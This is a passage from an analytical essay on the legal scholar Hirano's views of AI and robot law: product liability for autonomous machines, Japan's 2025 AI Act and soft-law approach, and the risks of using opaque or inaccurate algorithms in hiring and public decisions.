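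Japanese courts draw similar inferences. According to METI, they have found products defective when the victim used the product normally and something abnormal happened that caused harm. Chuo University's syllabus for Hirano's 2025 graduate course lists his comment on one such case. A properly maintained military helicopter lost engine power and came down, and the court did not require proof of a specific defect. Abnormal behaviour is harder to define for an autonomous machine, because it is meant to vary what it does. METI thinks a robot that suddenly drives dangerously for no reason would be behaving abnormally. If the robot's surroundings might explain the movement, the victim may have to prove that the movement departed from the intended design.

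Software updates complicate all three tests, because a defect normally has to exist when the manufacturer delivers the product. A faulty update might make a secure car vulnerable a year after it leaves the factory. Some of METI's experts would apply the Act only if the delivered product already had a problem that made an update necessary. Others would count faults up to the latest update, because the manufacturer planned the updates from the start and controls them. The second view fits these products better, although it stretches the ordinary meaning of "delivery". Hirano expects manufacturers' duties after sale to grow either way, because they can now identify their customers and reach them through the network.

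### The Toyota ruling

Opacity makes these problems worse, because a victim cannot point to a fault that nobody can trace. Hirano's main example is a 2013 ruling by a federal court in California on unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. The driver of a 2005 Camry said it had sped up by itself. Toyota said she had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Her side could not identify a specific software failure, and the Camry's software kept no record of its failures.

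Toyota asked for judgment without a trial, but the court held that a jury could infer a defect. If the jurors believed that the driver had not pressed the wrong pedal, the car must have malfunctioned. The lack of any recorded failure would have helped Toyota if the software had recorded its failures, but it did not, so the court found the lack of evidence "merely inconclusive". The court also quoted an older case in which the judges had refused to let manufacturers escape liability just because a defect destroys the evidence of itself.

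The ruling established only that the claim could go to a jury, not that the Camry was defective. But it gives manufacturers a good reason to keep records. A company whose cars log their failures can defend itself with a log that shows no failure, instead of having to rely on persuading the jury that the driver made a mistake.

Hirano also wants traceability so that engineers can correct a system after it fails. He mentions AlphaGo, the Go program that lost one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, reportedly after a move its developers could not explain. A log only partly solves this problem, because it may show what a neural network received and did but not why it did it.

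### Whether saving the occupant is negligent

In the school bus case from 2016, a self-driving car must either hit a bus full of children or sacrifice its only occupant. The manufacturer could not resolve this case with the safety principle, but the American tort scholar Mark Geistfeld thinks it can with negligence law. According to Hirano's summary of Geistfeld's 2017 article, *A Road Map for Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer would be negligent if it designed the car to save its few occupants at the expense of many bystanders.

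Geistfeld relies on the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent for failing to take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. If both crashes are certain to be fatal, turning would kill one person and going straight would kill 31 to 41, counting the bus driver. If every life also counts equally, B is far below PL, so the manufacturer should have designed the car to turn. Geistfeld compares the problem to that of large SUVs, which protect the people inside but endanger those in smaller cars.

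This gives manufacturers a financial reason to protect the children, despite the commercial temptation to protect the customer. But the formula gives a clear answer only because the children far outnumber the car's occupants. If the choice is between one occupant and one pedestrian, B equals PL and the formula gives no reason to swerve. A real car would also have to estimate how many people were on the bus and how likely each crash was to be fatal. Anyone who rejects utilitarianism will not accept that a court can settle the matter by counting lives.

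### Strict liability and no-fault compensation

A legislature could avoid arguments about fault and defect by making someone pay whenever the machine causes harm. In October 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI. For other AI systems, it wanted operators to be liable unless they could show they had taken care.

In his 2021 slides, Hirano argues that the high-risk proposal is less like product liability than like American liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as demolishing a building with dynamite in a residential area. Neither the proposal nor the American rule requires a defect, and both apply even to someone who took every precaution. They therefore discourage the activity itself, while negligence liability encourages people to carry it out more carefully.

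Hirano connects liability to who can prevent the accident. Bystanders can do little to protect themselves from dynamite, so it makes sense to put all the pressure to prevent accidents on the person using it. But when a customer is burned by spilled hot coffee, both the seller and the customer could have prevented it. Hatsuru Morita of Tohoku University had applied similar reasoning to AI in *AIの法規整をめぐる基本的な考え方* (2017) ("Basic Ideas on the Legal Regulation of AI"). Morita argues that because nobody can build a perfect AI, accidents often result from what both the developer and the user did, which favours rules based on negligence.

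Dynamite is a poor comparison for self-driving cars. American law treats an activity as abnormally dangerous only if it remains highly risky despite reasonable care and is not in common use. Self-driving cars might not meet the first condition if they drive better than people, and would not meet the second if they become popular. Hirano's 2018 slides include an American government estimate that 94% of crashes involve human choice or error. If automation prevented even a fraction of those crashes, discouraging it could lead to more deaths, though the estimate doesn't mean that automation would prevent all of them.

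Hirano also asked whether the binding rules in the Parliament's plan would have a chilling effect, whether industry had agreed to them, and why about a dozen countries seemed to disagree. He objected that the report used hypothetical cases instead of real ones. This objection is odd because he defends imaginary cases in the same slides as a way to think about AGI. He could reply that a hypothetical is enough for voluntary guidelines but not for a law that makes people pay.

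Hirano tentatively preferred something like New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, a public body that pays for accidental injuries regardless of fault. In return, injured people mostly give up the right to sue for compensation. His reasons were that lawsuits are expensive and may put the blame on the wrong person. He also wondered about setting up a legal entity for each vehicle, with enough capital to pay the vehicle's victims.

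A New Zealand-style scheme would close the liability gap for injuries, because nobody would need to find the fault in the software. But manufacturers would have less reason to avoid selling dangerous machines, unless the scheme charged them according to their accident records or regulators intervened. Hirano doesn't explain in his slides how he would replace the lost deterrent.

Japanese law already partly closes the liability gap for cars. Under the Automobile Liability Security Act, whoever operates a car for their own benefit must pay for any death or injury it causes unless they can prove that they and the driver took care, that the victim or another third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect or malfunction. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim without explaining what went wrong in the software. This leaves a narrow gap for self-driving cars, the usual example of the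 problem, and a wider one for robots in warehouses or shops.

### What Europe and Japan did next

The EU did not adopt the Parliament's plan. According to slides presented to the Consumer Commission and published by the Cabinet Office (2025), the European Commission proposed two directives in September 2022. One would update product liability rules, and the other would cover harm caused through fault, such as discrimination by AI that selects people. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the fault-based proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

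The EU kept the new Product Liability Directive, which took effect in December 2024 and treats software, including AI, as a product. According to a June 2025 Cabinet Office note, the new rules apply to products newly placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Europe thus chose to extend liability for defects rather than impose the strict liability for operators that Hirano had questioned.

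Japan has so far kept its Act and tried to explain how it applies. METI set up a study group in August 2025 because, as its founding paper put it, uncertainty about liability was making companies hesitate to develop and adopt AI. The group's guidance, published on 9 April 2026, creates no new rules and does not bind the courts. Its most useful example for robot law is an autonomous robot that carries goods around a warehouse and hits a worker:

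| Cause of the collision | Likely result under METI's guidance |
|---|---|
| A bug disables the robot's protective stop | Design defect, so the manufacturer is liable |
| The warehouse company ignores instructions to clean the sensors | Probably no defect if the robot could detect and warn of the problem; the warehouse company may be liable |
| The worker steps out suddenly and the image-recognition AI misses an unusual silhouette, although the protective stop works | Probably no design defect; the warehouse company may be liable if it failed to take precautions |

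To decide whether the design was defective, METI would mainly ask whether a reasonable alternative design could have prevented the accident. It would also compare the robot's accident record with that of earlier methods and ask whether a human forklift driver would have avoided the collision, but it doubts that either comparison will be enough, partly because there is little data on such robots. The main criterion is close to the American test that Hirano has urged Japan to adopt. He was not a member of the study group, so the guidance is stronger evidence that the test is useful than that he influenced the group.

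METI also interprets the Act fairly broadly on software. If a robot's maker supplies a diagnostic AI as part of the same system and displays its advice on the robot's screen, the AI can count as part of the product even when it runs on a remote server. But the Act covers only movable goods, so guidance cannot extend it to software sold on its own. That would take legislation, and on 29 June 2026 the Consumer Commission (2026) was still hearing evidence on the Act's problems from a risk consultancy and a lawyer.

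## Soft law, Japan's AI Act and decisions that should not be left to AI

Hirano has long defended Japan's preference for voluntary guidelines over binding AI law. He has also come to think that companies should be cautious about leaving some decisions to AI, especially whom to hire, and he accepts that legal regulation may be necessary there.

### Three approaches to AI

In his 2022 slides, Hirano divides AI policy into three approaches. The EU follows the precautionary principle and regulates a risky technology before harm appears. The United States prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets companies try things first. Japan relies on non-binding norms.

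The comparison mixes two questions. Precaution and permissionless innovation concern when a government should act, while soft and hard law differ in whether the rules are binding. A voluntary guideline can also be precautionary. For example, Hirano wanted Japan's guidelines to cover AGI although no one had built it yet.

The American label fits least well, as Hirano partly recognises. In his 2026 interview with Science Portal, he warns against looking only at the federal government, because states such as Illinois have passed their own AI laws. His 2023 slides, *AIの判断に対するヒトの最終決定権の限界* ("The Limits of Humans' Final Say over AI Decisions"), list hiring laws in Illinois, Maryland and New York City. New York City's law requires an independent bias audit and publication of the results.

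Akira Saito, an emeritus professor at Kobe University, and two fellow lawyers give newer examples in *日本のAI法制* ("Japan's AI Legislation", 2026). California can fine developers of the most advanced AI up to $1 million per violation, and a Colorado law on automated decisions about consumers takes effect in January 2027. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. The EU has postponed many of its requirements for high-risk AI systems.

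| Place | Hirano's label | Rules on AI in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Precaution | Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions; the AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| United States | Permissionless innovation | No comprehensive federal AI law, but binding rules in some states and in New York City |
| Japan | Non-binding norms | Voluntary AI guidelines, alongside general laws |

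Hirano's labels therefore describe national attitudes better than they describe the rules an employer faces.

### The case for soft law

Hirano's main argument for soft law is that AI changes quickly. A statute written for today's systems may be useless for later ones, and if it is too strict, it may deter inventions that would have saved many lives. A guideline is easier to revise when its drafters turn out to be wrong.

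He also distrusts laws made out of fear. Following the American law professor Cass Sunstein, Hirano argues that frightened people ignore the probability of an accident and the benefits of the technology. He gives the example of countries that refused food from Fukushima even though it was not radioactive.

This is in some tension with the passage in *Robot Law* that Ikeda admires, where Hirano invokes nuclear disasters against critics of basic principles. The two positions are compatible, since a reactor can be dangerous while a particular fish is safe, and voluntary principles are much less burdensome than a ban. But a comparison with nuclear disaster is the kind of vivid image that makes people forget about probability, as are the films Hirano uses in his teaching.

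Hirano adds that Japan does not have to share every European value. He points out that countries rank risks differently and suggests that Japanese people may fear nuclear accidents more than Europeans do. His main example is the 2017 report of Germany's ethics commission on self-driving cars, which he thinks adopts "absolute deontology", or duties without exceptions. The commission's ninth rule forbids cars from choosing victims by age or other personal features. Hirano contrasts this with the Moral Machine experiment, published in *Nature* in 2018, which found that the public strongly prefers to spare the young.

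The example is weaker than it looks. In the passage Hirano quotes, the *Nature* researchers note that the ninth rule leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, so "absolute" is too strong. They also say that policymakers need not follow public opinion. The example contrasts a German commission with the public, not Europe with Japan. Its rules were also official guidelines, so they are a poor example of European hard law.

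Hirano concedes that nobody can enforce soft law. The company Preferred Networks illustrates both what soft law can achieve and its limits. In *AIの法制度について* (2024) ("On the Legal System for AI"), it told a government study group that the existing guidelines were the right framework for now. It doubted that Japan had enough evidence of harm to justify a law, and warned that a country that started with strict rules and relaxed them later would already have lost to its competitors. Yet its own terms of use forbid customers to use its language model's output for important decisions about employment, education or credit. No AI law required this ban, and an employer who dislikes it can buy from another company.

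### The 2025 AI Act

The study group, which included Hirano, recommended a law anyway. The government's one-page summary gives two reasons: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many of its citizens were uneasy about it. The Diet passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September.

The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), mostly tells the government what to do. Three articles matter most for controlling risk:

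- **Article 13:** the government is to draw up guidelines in line with international norms.
- **Article 16:** the government is to analyse cases in which improper uses of AI have infringed people's rights, consider countermeasures, and give companies guidance and advice.
- **Article 7:** businesses that develop, supply or use AI must cooperate with the government's measures.

The Act contains no penalties. It creates a headquarters made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, and requires the government to review the law in light of later developments.

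Hirano calls the Act "semi-hard law" because it is a statute but has no sanctions. Besides repeating his usual worry about discouraging innovation, he told Science Portal that a legislature needs facts to justify regulation and that many of AI's risks are still speculative.

Saito and colleagues call the Act a basic law, one that sets out principles and leaves the detail to guidelines. This term is more informative than "semi-hard" because it shows whom the Act binds. Its firmest duties fall on the government, and it gives companies little to obey. Saito and colleagues note that a company need only "endeavour" to use AI but "must" cooperate. According to Hirano, though, the government told the Diet that cooperation was also only a best-efforts duty. A company that refused would face official guidance and perhaps bad publicity, since Saito and colleagues mention press reports that the government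 may name companies in some cases.

Critics in the Diet thought these duties were too weak. Hirano replies that it is hard to define the conditions for punishing a problem that has not yet happened. He would first enforce existing laws properly, and if they failed, legislators could see where the gaps were. His precedent is Japan's Equal Employment Opportunity Act, which became a regulatory law only through amendment. He thinks AI regulation may follow the same path, with new rules for specific risks added to the laws that govern particular industries.

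This is sensible for dangers that nobody has seen yet, but it works less well for hiring. Enforcement can reveal a gap only if somebody notices the harm. An applicant whom software rejects without giving a reason cannot know whether it discriminated against her, so a low number of complaints might wrongly suggest that there are few problems.

Article 16 could help because it doesn't require a complaint before an investigation. In his March 2025 slides, Hirano connects the Act's phrase "inappropriate methods" with automated decision-making. But the Act's list of dangers includes crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, not discrimination. A lower house committee also asked the government to protect trade secrets and avoid demanding too much disclosure when it investigates. That request is understandable, but trade secrets often stop people from checking an algorithm.

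The government issued its non-binding guidelines under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. According to Saito and colleagues, the guidelines list ten considerations, including fairness, safety and transparency, and five kinds of action the government asks companies to take, such as involving senior managers in monitoring AI.

The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in its December 2025 comments on the draft that it had only about a week to respond. It also feared that strict procedures would hinder new research. The first complaint is stronger, because guidelines that depend on voluntary effort work only if companies believe in them.

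The cabinet adopted its first AI plan four days after the guidelines and a second on 14 July 2026. In the second, it promised more agile use of Article 16 and constant review of the rules, including the Act itself. The same lower house committee had asked the government to consider regulation if existing laws could not handle new risks. Saito and colleagues therefore see the Act as a starting point for stricter rules. This fits Hirano's expectation, but the promise to review the Act does not commit the government to tightening it.

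### Why hiring worries him

Hirano became interested in the use of AI in hiring when students from his first seminar told him they had failed AI interviews. When he asked why, they said they didn't know or that nothing could be done. He was surprised that they accepted a machine's decision about something so important.

Masatoshi Oki, in *HRテックにおけるAI活用の法的問題* ("Legal Problems of Using AI in HR Tech"), describes AI that grades application forms and notes that Japan had no regulation aimed specifically at personnel technology.

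Hirano first objects that the predictions may be wrong. Software that searches data for patterns finds correlations, which need not be causes. His 2023 slides cite an algorithm that identified being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school as the signs of a successful employee. The company HireVue claimed to assess applicants' minds and personalities from video interviews. It dropped facial analysis after a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, but continued to analyse voices.

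Employers also rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done over a career. Hirano told Science Portal that such predictions may be closer to fortune-telling than science.

In *Algorithm Aversion or Automation Bias in AI Hiring* (2024), Hirano explains that having a human make the final decision, as companies often say they do, may not help because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In 2003 an American Patriot missile crew trusted a system that had mistaken a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile, and killed the two airmen on board.

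His counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer warning of five American missiles was false. Petrov expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, and ground radar showed none. A recruiter looking at a low score usually has no independent evidence to check it against. She also never sees the consequences of wrongly rejecting someone, because the applicant goes away.

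Hirano therefore argues that anyone who wants to replace human judgment with AI should have to prove that the AI is more accurate, through regular internal audits, independent audits with published results, plain explanations and checks by outside researchers. He would not ask this of a machine that sorts cucumbers. In 2026 he went further and told Science Portal that regulation would be "entirely appropriate" where companies could not offer an acceptable service. He would not exempt start-ups, just as courts do not excuse a small family restaurant that poisons its customers.

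Shuichi Takano and colleagues start instead from the benefits. In *人材評価におけるAIプロファイリングの活用* ("Using AI Profiling in Personnel Evaluation", 2026), they want companies to use profiling in hiring and placement to make the most of people's abilities, and they propose safeguards. Hirano also wants good governance, but he wants proof of accuracy before companies use the software at all.

### Houston and Michigan

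Hirano's main example of opacity is a lawsuit in Houston, Texas. The school district rated teachers with an algorithm called EVAAS and dismissed those with the lowest scores or did not renew their contracts. The vendor, SAS, kept the source code secret even from the district, so nobody could check a score by recalculating it. The teachers and their union sued. In 2017 a federal court found that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores and could unfairly lose their jobs because of a mistake.

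In the interview, Hirano says the court ruled that the district could no longer use the algorithm. That seems too strong, because his 2025 slides link to a news report that the two sides settled that October. The court's reasoning is still a good argument against secret scores.

It is harder to apply to his students. The American constitution's guarantee of due process restrains public bodies, and it protected jobs the teachers already had. A student applying to a private company has neither advantage. In the 1973 Mitsubishi Plastics case, Japan's Supreme Court held that employers may in principle hire whom they choose unless the law specifically restricts them. In a note to his 2024 paper, Hirano cites the legal scholar Masanobu Mitsui's argument that employers nevertheless have a duty to hire fairly. Uncertainty about that duty would be a reason to legislate rather than wait for the courts.

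Hirano's example of inaccuracy is Michigan, which used a system called MiDAS to decide automatically whether people claiming unemployment benefit had committed fraud. He says 93% of its decisions were wrong. He calls these errors false positives, so the figure presumably means that 93% of the people accused of fraud were innocent, not that the system misjudged 93% of all claims.

He cites no audit for the figure, and the judges in the 2019 appeal he discusses did not need to verify it, because they were deciding only whether the claimants had alleged enough for their case against state officials to continue. Even a much lower error rate would be alarming in a system that accuses people of fraud.

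### Mechanical decisions and value judgments

Hirano would let AI make "mechanical decisions", such as whether a tennis ball was in, but is wary of using it for "value judgments" such as hiring and promotion. He told Science Portal that statistics cannot fully capture the value of the baseball player Shohei Ohtani, because they miss his leadership and his effect on teammates.

The Michigan case shows that this distinction is not enough by itself. Whether someone lied on a form is mostly a question of fact, but a wrong finding can ruin that person. Hirano covers such cases by separately warning about decisions that affect people's lives or rights.

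In the 2024 paper he explains the distinction using the American contrast between rules and standards. A machine can apply a rule such as "Do not exceed 55 mph", but a standard such as "Drive at a reasonable speed" requires someone to weigh the circumstances.

He then considers software that rejects anyone with a gap of more than six months in their résumé. It might reject a capable woman who took time off to have a child and is ready to return. Hirano blames the AI for failing to understand context. That is debatable, because the software only measures the gap, and the employer made the value judgment that a gap should count against applicants when setting up the filter. A clerk with the same instructions would have rejected her too. Hirano is more convincing when he warns that cheap automation tempts employers to use rigid rules where they need judgment.

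In his 2025 slides, Hirano also uses a baseball example to illustrate discretion. After Ohtani became the first player to reach 50 home runs and 50 stolen bases in a season, the opposing pitcher took longer than the permitted 15 seconds to throw to the next batter, but the umpire did not penalise him. A clock could have made that decision as easily as a camera calls a tennis ball out. Whether to leave such a decision to a machine therefore depends both on whether the machine can apply the rule and on whether people want to allow exceptions to it.

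Progress in AI has also weakened his argument about context. Some of the software he criticised searched for keywords, and could reject an applicant who wrote "programming" when the employer had asked for "code". By 2026 language models could easily recognise that the two words were related, and could interpret a letter explaining a career break. Hirano wrote in the paper that his conclusions might change if AI overcame its limits. But these models may still give applicants scores that nobody can check.

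### Biased humans

Hirano discusses the objection, raised by American legal scholars such as Andrew Keane Woods, that human recruiters can be biased and opaque too. Amazon abandoned a hiring system that disadvantaged women, but Woods points out that nobody showed it was worse than the company's human recruiters. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake tend to avoid it, even when it predicts better than humans do. They called this "algorithm aversion". Hirano finds it plausible that people overestimate the danger of AI because stories like Amazon's are memorable.

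Hirano argues that human prejudice doesn't excuse prejudiced software, and that society should correct both. He compares the excuse to a Japanese joke that there is nothing to be afraid of if everyone crosses at a red light together. Human prejudice can be reduced. Orchestras, for instance, hired more women after they began holding auditions behind a screen. He also rejects human opacity as an excuse for opaque AI. Universities no longer let one professor pass or fail a thesis without giving reasons, and he thinks AI should have to meet the same standard.

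This is a good reply to anyone who wants to excuse biased software, but an employer can't use it to choose between recruiters and software today. If the recruiters are more biased than the software, keeping them will harm applicants. Hirano favours humans by default because they make these decisions now, but that doesn't show they make them well. His remark about fortune-telling applies to human interviewers too, since they also don't learn how rejected applicants would have done. And, as he admits, companies rarely explain their rejections, whether a person or software makes them.

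A better reason to be stricter with software is that one vendor's mistake can shut the same person out of many companies, while a prejudiced interviewer usually affects hiring at only one. But software is easier to test. An auditor can submit the same résumé thousands of times under a man's name and a woman's name, and employers could compare the results with their recruiters' record to see which was fairer.

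Hirano would be reluctant to use the software even if it outperformed human interviewers. He argues in the paper that judging people by the group they resemble fails to treat them as individuals, even when the prediction is accurate. Some applicants seem to agree. In a 2021 Japanese survey experiment that he cites in his 2023 slides, people felt that interviews conducted only by humans judged their individuality better. But a woman whom human interviewers have repeatedly rejected because of her sex might prefer the software.
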